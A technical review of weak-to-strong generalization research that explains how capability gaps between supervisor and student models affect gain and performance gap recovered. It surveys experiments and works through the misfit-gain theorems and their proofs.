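# When a larger capability gap helps or hurts weak-to-strong generalization: what the theory predicts

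## What is the capability gap, and how is its effect measured?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model, trained only on the predictions of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model as a stand-in for the person. The less capable model is the supervisor, the more capable one is the student, and the difference between them is the capability gap. Whether a larger gap helps or hurts depends a good deal on how one defines "gap" and "helps".

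### The three-step experiment

A modern model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it processes a very large body of text or images, without being trained for any single task, and learns to turn any input into a long list of numbers, called features. This list is the model's representation of the input. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. The simplest kind leaves the representation frozen and fits only a linear function, which is a weighted sum of the features. Other kinds adjust the whole network.

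Burns and colleagues used three fine-tuning runs in their experiment. First, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels to make the supervisor. Next, the supervisor labeled examples it had not seen, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels. That copy's performance is the ceiling, a rough measure of how well the student could do with correct labels. The procedure has barely changed since. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, uses the same three steps.

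For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and used it to label the other half. A model usually does better on its own training examples than on new ones, so labels for the first half would have shown the student too few of the supervisor's mistakes. The weak labels were soft, which means they gave the supervisor's probability for each answer. All 22 tasks were yes/no questions with balanced answers, so guessing scores 50%.

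Training adjusts the student to lower a loss, a number that grows as the student's outputs move away from the labels. For numerical predictions the usual loss is squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and label. For choices among categories it is cross-entropy, which penalises the student heavily for giving low probability to an answer that the label favours. Burns and colleagues used cross-entropy for their language tasks, while much of the theory uses squared error, which behaves like a squared distance and lets theorists reason geometrically. Results for one loss need not carry over to the other. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) analyses both. According to the paper, a larger student helps under squared error by bringing the student closer to an averaged version of its supervisor. Under cross-entropy,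 its analysis suggests that it helps instead to make the student's predictions less spread out over the possible answers.

### Gain and performance gap recovered

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70%, and the ceiling model 80%. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's error: 40% minus 30%, or 10 percentage points. Performance gap recovered (PGR) divides the gain by the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling:

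PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor) = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5

A PGR of 1 means the errors in the weak labels did not hurt the student's performance, and a PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor. The same definitions apply to squared error, where the gain is the difference between two mean squared errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes whether weak-to-strong generalization occurs, which requires only that the student's error be lower than the supervisor's, from how good it is, which PGR measures.

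PGR is a ratio, so it can take extreme values when its denominator, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, is small. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tested weak-to-strong generalization with openly available language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their supervisor, Mistral-7B, scored 11.6%, and their student, Llama3-8B, scored 9.2%, against a ceiling of 12.6%. The student scored only 2.4 points below its supervisor, but its PGR was −2.43 because the supervisor and the ceiling were one point apart. On an ethics benchmark, the same supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling model only 86.5%, and Guo and Yang treated PGR as invalid there. PGR is therefore least reliable at small gaps, which is a problem when plotting it against the size of the gap.

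The ceiling also varies from paper to paper. Guo and Yang train the ceiling model on the same examples that the supervisor labeled. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, add the supervisor's own training set to those examples, which should raise the ceiling slightly and lower PGR. They also use the outperforming ratio, which compares the student's error with that of a copy fine-tuned directly on the few correct labels used to train the supervisor. A student can do much better than its supervisor and still do worse than that copy, in which case it would have been better to train on the correct labels directly.

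### Size, ceiling accuracy and representation

Burns and colleagues measured the gap in pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining. Their largest model took about ten million times the compute of their smallest. An advantage of using compute or parameter count (the number of adjustable weights in a model) is that a developer knows both before weak-to-strong training begins.

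One can also measure the gap as a difference in accuracy, the ceiling minus the supervisor's score. This difference is the denominator of PGR. It is specific to each task, and measuring it requires correct labels, which would be missing in the situation that motivates the research.

Theorists mostly work with the quality of a model's representation. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats a model as strong if a simple function of its features, typically a linear one, can come close to the truth. Dong and colleagues measure two aspects of this quality. Approximation error is the smallest squared error that any linear function of a model's features can reach on the task. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the relevant features vary, and stronger models often need fewer. They also measure how much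 the two models' feature directions overlap, which is a property of the pair rather than of either model. Two pairs could therefore match in size and accuracy and still have different gaps in this sense.

These measures can give different results for the same pair of models. Guo and Yang's Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B both have about seven billion parameters, but after fine-tuning on correct labels, Llama2-7B scored 40.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and Mistral-7B scored 57.9%, a gap of more than 17 points. Charikar and colleagues found a starker difference with small artificial networks. They pretrained a 2-layer and an 8-layer network, at first on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each, then on five tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the 2-layer network learned the better representation, and the models swapped roles, with the 8-layer network behaving as the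 weak model.

The student's accuracy before fine-tuning is a separate quantity from its capability, though the two are easily confused. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, which is what the student already represents and the supervisor does not. A student can start below its supervisor on the task and still be the stronger model if its ceiling or its representation is better.

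### Widening the gap from either end

The capability gap can grow because the supervisor gets weaker or because the student gets stronger. Both changes can affect gain and PGR in the same way while moving the student's accuracy in opposite directions.

In an image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues gave labels from the same supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, to two students with representations of different quality. Guo and Yang's MMLU runs allow the reverse comparison, with two supervisors of different accuracy and the same student, Llama3-8B.

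| What changes | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, weaker student (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 0.58 |
| Images, stronger student (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 0.42 |
| MMLU, stronger supervisor (Mistral-7B) | 57.9% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 0.9 points | 0.31 |
| MMLU, weaker supervisor (Llama2-7B) | 40.4% | 44.8% | 60.9% | 4.4 points | 0.22 |

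In both pairs, the wider gap goes with a larger gain and a lower PGR. But the stronger image student finished 3.5 points ahead of the weaker one, while the MMLU student with the weaker supervisor finished 14 points behind the one with the stronger supervisor. Someone who chose the supervisor by gain alone would have picked Llama2-7B and ended up with a much worse model. These are single comparisons, and they are not perfectly controlled. For example, Burns and colleagues trained on top of ResNet-50 for 20 passes through the data but on top of ViT-B/8 for only 5. Still, details of the setup are unlikely to explain a 14-point difference.

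The arithmetic behind this is short. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives

student error = ceiling error + (1 − PGR) × (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the student is fixed, so is the ceiling error. A weaker supervisor then widens the accuracy gap, so PGR has to rise for the student's accuracy to stay the same. In the 60/70/80 example, replacing the supervisor with one at 55% would require a PGR of 0.6 to keep the student at 70%. The gain over the supervisor would rise from 10 points to 15, even though the student would be no more accurate. Strengthening the student lowers the ceiling error, so the student can improve even while PGR falls.

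The same asymmetry appears inside the theory. Dong and colleagues bound one part of the student's squared error, the bias, which is what remains after averaging out the noise in the training labels. Write ρ_w and ρ_s for the approximation errors of supervisor and student, d_w for the supervisor's intrinsic dimension, and n for the number of correct labels it trained on. The bias is then at most

ρ_w × (1 + d_w / (n − d_w − 1)) + ρ_s

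Take d_w = 100 and n = 301, so that the factor in brackets is 1.5. If the supervisor's approximation error goes up by 0.01, the bound rises by 0.015. If the student's goes down by 0.01, the bound falls by 0.01. Either change widens the difference ρ_w − ρ_s by exactly the same amount. A claim about "the gap" that does not name the end that moved is, for this reason, hardly a claim at all. (The formula is an upper limit, and noise dominates the error in the cases Dong and colleagues care most about, but the noise term also treats the two models differently.)

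Experiments on the capability gap sometimes change both the supervisor and the student at once. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a modified training method, changes only the supervisor in one comparison, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter student improves more with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The paper also reports that larger students improve more, but that comparison changes both models, from a 1.5-billion supervisor and 3-billion student to a 3-billion supervisor and 7-billion student.

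PGR can also mislead in the other direction. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, training the supervisor on more correct labels reduces the noise that reaches the student, but the guaranteed PGR can fall because the improved supervisor leaves less to recover. PGR also fell in their simulations. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that when a student learns from a weighted mixture of supervisors, choosing the weights to maximise gain can leave the student arbitrarily worse off than choosing them to minimise its error. The student's error is therefore the relevant measure for a developer who wants a good model, while gain and PGR are better suited to studying how much the student added to what its supervisor supplied.

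### Why the student does not simply copy

Any gain still needs explaining, because training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. If the two agreed on every test question, they would have the same accuracy, and both gain and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues expected this outcome from plain fine-tuning with unlimited data.

Students may copy their supervisor in smaller experiments too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, to supervise larger models from the same family with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. With longer training, the students matched the weak labels more closely, and their accuracy fell towards the supervisor's.

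Any theory of weak-to-strong generalization must explain what stops the student from copying the supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), in its survey of earlier work, describes a framework in which the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. In Li and Cai's account, the student's representation cannot express some of the errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the student from fitting every fluctuation in the labels. They also propose a separate mechanism, in which the student's pretraining already covers features the supervisor cannot capture. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that existing explanations usually rely on a difference in how the supervisor and student are trained, and it studies a setting in which both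 fit the same kind of linear function.

What a theory predicts about the gap depends largely on what it says stops the student from copying the supervisor's errors. If the student's features cannot express those errors, a student with many more features may be able to learn them. If pretraining has already taught the student most of the task, more pretraining should help, and the supervisor may need to do little more than identify the task. If regularisation or a short training run stops the copying, the sizes of the two models may matter less than how closely the student is trained to fit the labels.

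## What happens in experiments when the gap widens?

The gap sweep by Burns and colleagues is still the natural starting point. Their models shared the same general architecture and pretraining data, so they differed almost only in scale. The largest student was GPT-4, and the models spanned a ten-million-fold range of compute, far wider than in the later sweeps below. They tried three kinds of task and found a different trend on each.

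### Three tasks, three trends

The 22 language tasks cover subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess setting, a model read the moves leading up to a puzzle position and had to produce the best next move. Each supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, then labelled another 50,000 for the student. The third setting was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such models to score replies while they train a chatbot. Burns and colleagues took their examples from data used to develop ChatGPT.

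| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Roughly flat |
| Typical PGR | Above 20% at the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Above 40% at some small gaps, near zero with the smallest supervisors | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Weak labels | Probabilities | Single moves | Probabilities |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
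| Early stopping | Yes, judged on weak labels | No | No |

On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the supervisor as well as that of the student. Widening the gap from the student's end therefore raised PGR, and widening it from the supervisor's end lowered it. (These are medians. Individual datasets varied a good deal.)

On chess, students of the smallest supervisors reached about the same accuracy regardless of student size. Larger students had higher ceilings, so PGR fell as student size increased. With better supervisors, accuracy levelled off as the students grew, and Burns and colleagues suspected that it might eventually decline. Some large students with very weak supervisors ended up worse at chess than they had been before fine-tuning. The pretraining data had included games between fairly strong players, and the weak labels may have displaced some of what the models had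 learned from them. PGR does not measure this damage because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

Part of the contrast between chess and language could come from differences in training, shown in the lower rows of the table. Chess students made five passes through their labels without early stopping. Language students made two, and Burns and colleagues kept the version that best matched held-out weak labels. Longer training gives a student more opportunity to copy the weak labels.

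Burns and colleagues did not know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. But when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which reply people had preferred, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The student's familiarity with the material therefore seems to matter even when model sizes stay fixed.

They also repeated a subset of the language experiments with linear functions on frozen representations. The trends looked similar, which is encouraging for the theory because many of its proofs assume this simpler kind of training. But with correct labels, the linear version averaged 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 82%, so a linear function of the frozen features misses part of what the model can do.

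### Larger students copy less but can still overfit

Burns and colleagues measured how much the student copied its supervisor by their agreement, the share of test questions on which both gave the same answer. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 15%.

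One might expect a larger student, with more capacity to fit any pattern, to share more of these mistakes. Burns and colleagues found the opposite. Larger students agreed less with their supervisor, and on the language tasks the decline was especially strong on the questions that the supervisor got wrong. They suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. (They also warn that future models may find human errors much easier to imitate.)

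Less agreement with their supervisors does not guarantee better students. On chess, agreement also fell as students grew, but PGR fell too. The large chess students must have often departed from their supervisors without finding the right move, or made about as many new mistakes as corrections. A theory therefore has to explain both why large students disagree more and when their disagreements are correct.

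The gap also affected when the student copied the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling at small gaps, the student's accuracy against the correct labels typically rose throughout training. At larger gaps, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorisation of repeated examples cannot be the cause. The student was presumably learning regularities in the supervisor's mistakes and applying them to new questions.

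Burns and colleagues estimated the harm from overfitting to weak labels by stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked. A real developer in this situation could not do this, because they would not have the correct labels. Stopping at that point improved PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it improved PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with using weak labels to decide when to stop.

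Larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's errors but also overfit more visibly. Both can happen if a large student quickly becomes much better than its supervisor and then loses part of that lead. It can finish with fewer copied errors than a small student even if it performed better halfway through training than at the end. Overfitting is less visible in a small student that never gets far ahead, because it has less of a lead to lose.

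In an extreme test of how ease of copying matters apart from the gap itself, Burns and colleagues kept the model sizes the same but included the supervisor's answer in every prompt, so the student could simply copy it. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

### Sweeps with open-weight models

Most later experiments use open-weight models and cover much smaller gaps. Some test only one pair of models. EleutherAI's interpretability team supervised Llama 3 8B with Qwen1.5-0.5B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the scores left room for improvement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, paired Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat with Qwen3-4B-Base on a chat preference task that closely resembles reward modelling. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. AI agents later reached 0.97 on the same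 problem, but they could have their answers scored against correct labels as often as they liked. One of the agents' best methods then gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Both experiments fit the 2023 results, but each tested only one gap, so neither can show a trend.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a range of students with one fixed supervisor in each of two model families. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, after plain training on randomly chosen weak labels. "Recovery", the paper's own measure, is the student's improvement over its accuracy before training, divided by the improvement it makes with correct labels. The last column applies the usual PGR formula to the same accuracies.

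| Supervisor | Student | Before training | Weak labels | Correct labels | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 86% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 76% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 82% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 87% | 0.97 |
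| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 91% | 0.91 |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48% | 0.85 |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% | 0.83 |

A wider gap did no harm in the Qwen3 family, but in the OLMo2 family weak labels became much less useful as the student grew. Weak labels improved the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student by 0.9 points, while correct labels would have improved it by 7.4. Its PGR of 0.83 is high only because it was already 30 points ahead of its supervisor before training, so recovery is more informative than PGR for students like this one. It is unclear why the two families differ, because their supervisors also differ in accuracy and two families are too few to isolate a cause.

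Chess results split the same way. With OLMo2-1B as the supervisor, a 1-billion-parameter student reached 34.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 37.7%, and a 13-billion-parameter student reached 38.3% against a ceiling of 54.5%. PGR therefore fell from 0.67 to 0.38, much as it did in 2023. But Qwen3-14B reached 38.1%, close to its ceiling of 39.9%, with labels from a supervisor that was right only 6.9% of the time.

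That last result is weaker evidence against the 2023 chess trend than it appears. Every model scored zero on the puzzles before training under this evaluation, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how to answer. The ceiling, set by the copy of Qwen3-14B trained on correct labels, also seems too low, because the same model did better (44.1%) when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on the more reliable weak labels. A ceiling that is too low inflates PGR.

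They also varied the supervisor while keeping the student, Qwen3-8B, fixed. They trained the student by reinforcement learning, in which it tried problems and was rewarded according to the weak labels, and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition. The student started at 18.9% accuracy and reached 26.0%, 27.2% and 26.8% with supervisors whose accuracies were 4.3%, 10.9% and 18.9%, respectively. Supervisor quality hardly mattered here, unlike in Guo and Yang's MMLU runs, where the difference was 14 points. A mostly wrong supervisor may be good enough when the student only needs help using abilities it already has, although Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that spurious rewards can also raise scores.

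Supervisor quality mattered much more when the student had to imitate written reasoning. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 students on step-by-step solutions written by smaller models. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, before this training. Solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor with 59.0% accuracy raised its score to 71.2%, while solutions from a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with 32.2% accuracy lowered it to 52.0%. By their version of PGR, which uses a copy of the student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling, the second student still recovered 41% of the gap, because it beat its supervisor by almost 20 points even though it scored 8 points lower than before training.

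Their averages over five benchmarks for the larger students resemble the 2023 language results. With the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the recovered share was 47% for a 14-billion-parameter student and 50% for a 32-billion-parameter one. With a 7-billion-parameter supervisor, the shares were 53% and 81%. Recovery therefore rose with the supervisor's size and, at least weakly, with the student's. They also report diminishing returns from supervisors beyond a moderate strength, and conclude that well-structured reasoning matters more than the supervisor's size or final accuracy.

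Some sweeps reveal little about the effect of the gap because the students learned almost nothing from the labels. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), Pythia-70M supervised five students, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about cause and effect. Plain training left all five between 50.0% and 50.8% accuracy, about what guessing would give.

The choice of test data can also reverse the result. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studies a related setting in which a smaller model's predictions help to pretrain a larger one from scratch. Every smaller supervisor made the 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, but smaller supervisors still generally helped on unfamiliar text and later tasks. Because this procedure differs from fine-tuning a pretrained student, the finding is weak evidence about the 2023 trends, but it shows the risk of judging a gap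 by one test set.

The amount of weakly labelled data can also matter. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites work by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding supervisor-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the capability gap was large. Model size may be the wrong variable to vary, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* instead uses 12 model pairs to test whether similarity between the two models predicts the gain.

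### Remedies that depend on the gap

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by rewarding the student for trusting its own answers. Their confidence loss combines two terms:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the weak label) + α × (distance from the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no)

Both distances are cross-entropies, and α sets the weight of the student's own answer. On the language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. It also reduced overfitting, so at wide gaps, stopping training at the ideal moment added only about 5 points of PGR instead of 15.

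Burns and colleagues set α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the comparison across sizes is not quite even. They also adjusted the rounding so that half the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which suits their balanced datasets but may not suit others. The direction of the result still makes sense, because reinforcing a student's own answers should help most when those answers are much better than the supervisor's.

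In EleutherAI's replication, the confidence loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the 2023 sweep, because EleutherAI estimates that its pair of models corresponds to a part of that sweep where the confidence loss made little difference.

The benefit of selecting better labels also grew with student size in one of the two model families that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested. They used a different dataset with correct labels to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, which of the supervisor's labels were correct. On the knowledge benchmarks, selecting labels this way rather than at random added 1.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 student, 4.4 for the 7-billion one and 6.2 for the 13-billion one. With Qwen3, the benefit stayed between 1.0 and 2.4 points and showed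 no such trend, perhaps because plain training already came close to the ceiling.

Bootstrapping replaces one wide gap with several narrow ones. The supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels data for the next, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried it on chess with two intermediate sizes between supervisor and final student. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas with direct training it had levelled off. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so the final student also benefited indirectly from more data. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues were not surprised, because PGR in those settings did not fall as the gap widened, which left less for smaller steps to improve.

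The Qwen3 chess experiments support that reasoning. A direct step from Qwen3-0.6B already worked well, and a plain chain of students improved Qwen3-14B only from 38.1% to 39.1%. With selected labels at every step, the chain improved it from 44.1% to 48.2%. EleutherAI tried a related idea, relabelling the data with the trained student and then training a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

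### What a theory of the gap has to reproduce

- PGR can rise with the size of the student and also with the size of the supervisor. No formula that depends only on the difference between them can produce both.
- With the supervisor fixed, a larger student can recover more, about the same or less, depending on the task and the model family.
- Larger students share fewer of their supervisor's errors even when nothing in the training objective discourages copying. Their extra disagreements are sometimes useful and sometimes not.
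- At wide gaps, accuracy can peak and decline within the first pass through the data. At small gaps it usually keeps rising.
- Reinforcing the student's own answers helps most at the widest gaps and can hurt at narrow ones.
- Intermediate models help where one large step works badly, as on chess in 2023, and add little elsewhere.
- A student can beat its supervisor and still end up worse than it was before training.

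## Why can disagreement with the supervisor measure the student's gain?

In the 2023 sweep, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, and on the language tasks they also recovered more of the performance gap. Misfit measures this disagreement as the student's average error when the supervisor's answers are treated as correct, so a developer can compute it without ground-truth labels. Charikar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the student's gain is at least as large as its misfit.

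Their theorem covers numerical predictions scored by squared error. The student's representation stays frozen, and fine-tuning selects one function of its features from a permitted set, such as all linear functions. Theorem 1 then gives

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1. The theorem needs three conditions:

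- Realizability: some permitted function of the student's features computes the truth exactly.
- Convexity: any weighted average of two permitted functions is also permitted.
- Exact minimisation: no permitted function has a smaller misfit than the trained student, measured over all inputs and not just a training sample.

It needs nothing from the supervisor, which can be any function at all.

### The proof

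We can treat every function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their outputs. The permitted functions form a region. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor, called the supervisor's projection onto the region. By realizability, the true function is also in the region.

1. The difference between truth and supervisor is (truth − student) + (student − supervisor). Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives supervisor error = student error + misfit + 2 × cross term, where the cross term is the average of (truth − student) × (student − supervisor). The theorem follows if the cross term is not negative.
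2. Now move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. The new function is a weighted average of the student and the truth. Both are permitted, so by convexity the new function is permitted as well.
3. The student already had the smallest possible misfit, so the move cannot reduce it. The misfit changes by 2t × cross term + t² × student error, and this sum must therefore be zero or more.
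4. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves only the cross term, which cannot be negative.

Geometrically, the lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the result is an inequality version of Pythagoras' theorem. Step 2 relies on realizability and convexity, and step 3 relies on exact minimisation.

With linear functions, the student can also move directly away from the truth without leaving the permitted set. The same argument then shows that the cross term cannot be positive either, so it is zero and the gain equals the misfit exactly.

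A small example shows how much depends on realizability. Suppose there are two equally common inputs and the student's features cannot tell them apart, so it has to give both the same answer. The supervisor answers 6 and 2. The closest the student can get is 4 and 4, with a misfit of 4. What this misfit means depends on the true answers:

| True answers | Supervisor error | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
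|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Only the first row satisfies realizability. In that row, the supervisor draws a false distinction between the inputs, and the student cannot copy it. In the last row, the distinction is real and the student loses it. A developer without correct labels would see the same supervisor, student and misfit in all three rows.

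### When the conditions hold only roughly

Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2 keeps convexity but relaxes the other two conditions. Let ε be the smallest error that any permitted function can reach, and n the number of weak labels. If all outputs stay within fixed limits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

Here C measures the complexity of the permitted set, and O(·) means "at most a constant times".

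The roots make these corrections larger than they look. Squared errors do not obey the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route), but their square roots do. The proof therefore has to take roots, add the distances and square the result, which multiplies the small distance √ε by larger ones. With unlimited weak labels, the full correction is

2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor error) + 2√(ε × D)

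where D is the squared distance between the trained student and the best permitted function. Take ε = 0.01, a supervisor error of 0.25 and D = 0.09. The correction comes to 0.18, so the theorem promises no gain until the misfit exceeds 0.18, even though the student's features allow an error as low as 0.01.

The fourth roots arise because the proof takes a square root twice. A finite sample determines the smallest misfit to within about 1/√n, and converting that error into a distance takes another square root. Halving the terms that depend on n therefore requires sixteen times as many weak labels. These are worst-case corrections, and the real loss may be much smaller.

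### Gain and misfit in experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial tasks. A randomly initialised 5-layer network turned eight input numbers into 16 "true" features, and each task was a random linear function of these features. They pretrained a 2-layer network as the supervisor and an 8-layer network as the student. For each of 100 new tasks, they fitted a linear function of the supervisor's features to 2,000 correct labels, then a linear function of the student's features to 2,000 labels from the supervisor. The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit.

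The gain was also nearly equal to the misfit when they gave the student the true features, but this is a weak test. The student's functions were linear and realizability held by construction, so the proof already implies equality apart from sampling and optimisation error. The pretrained version is more informative because realizability held only approximately. Another test was also more informative because it broke convexity by passing the linear function's output through a further nonlinear step. The gain still followed the misfit for all three nonlinear functions they tried.

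The next experiments tested predictions of molecules' physical properties, such as solubility. The student used MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) pretrained on molecules for 100 passes through the data. The supervisors were much narrower 2-layer transformers pretrained for two passes. Across three datasets, a larger misfit between student and supervisor generally came with a larger gain. On two of them, Lipop and the solubility dataset ESOL, the theorem's bound identified the best supervisor. Results on essay scoring and French reviews of public services were broadly similar.

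The experiments support a link between gain and misfit more firmly than they support misfit as a guaranteed minimum for the gain. On ESOL, the student's misfit with the widest supervisor exceeded that supervisor's error by 0.89. Theorem 1 would then put the student's squared error below zero, which is impossible, and the actual error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the correction terms in Theorem 2 are not negligible.

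The relation between misfit and gain can also reverse. When Charikar and colleagues made the 8-layer network supervise the 2-layer one, each unit of misfit went with about a unit of lost performance instead of a unit gained. The last row of the example above shows the same case. If the supervisor is nearly perfect, misfit is essentially the student's own error.

They found the same reversal without swapping the networks, in the runs with scarce pretraining data described earlier, where the 2-layer supervisor had the better representation. A developer who judged the capability gap by the number of layers would have interpreted the misfit as a gain when it was a loss.

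### From squared error to cross-entropy

Theorem 1 does not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it using Bregman divergences. To build one, take a bowl-shaped function ψ, draw its tangent at y, and measure how far the curve lies above that tangent at x:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y) × (x − y)

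Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives the squared difference (x − y)². Choosing ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities of "yes". Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the truth, so the student's gain is the same under either measure.

Unlike squared error, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.193 with 0.8 first and 0.223 with 0.5 first. Ordinary cross-entropy training puts the supervisor's probability first (forward KL). Bregman divergences satisfy their own version of the Pythagorean inequality, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju's result requires the student's probability to come first, so it covers students trained with reverse KL. For those students, given realizability and convexity, the gain in cross-entropy is at least the reverse KL divergence between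 student and supervisor.

Convexity is harder to satisfy in classification, because a simple classifier converts a weighted sum of features to a probability with an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves generally doesn't have the same form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by having the student average the probabilities of k classifiers that share its features. The guarantee then weakens by a term that shrinks like 1/√k, provided the classifiers do not give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. With c classes, the term grows to about √(c/k).

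Most of the experiments used k = 100. On artificial tasks, gain and misfit were again nearly equal, though the match was noisier with 100 classes. In other experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger versions on four text classification datasets. All the students had a lower test loss than their supervisor, and larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss.

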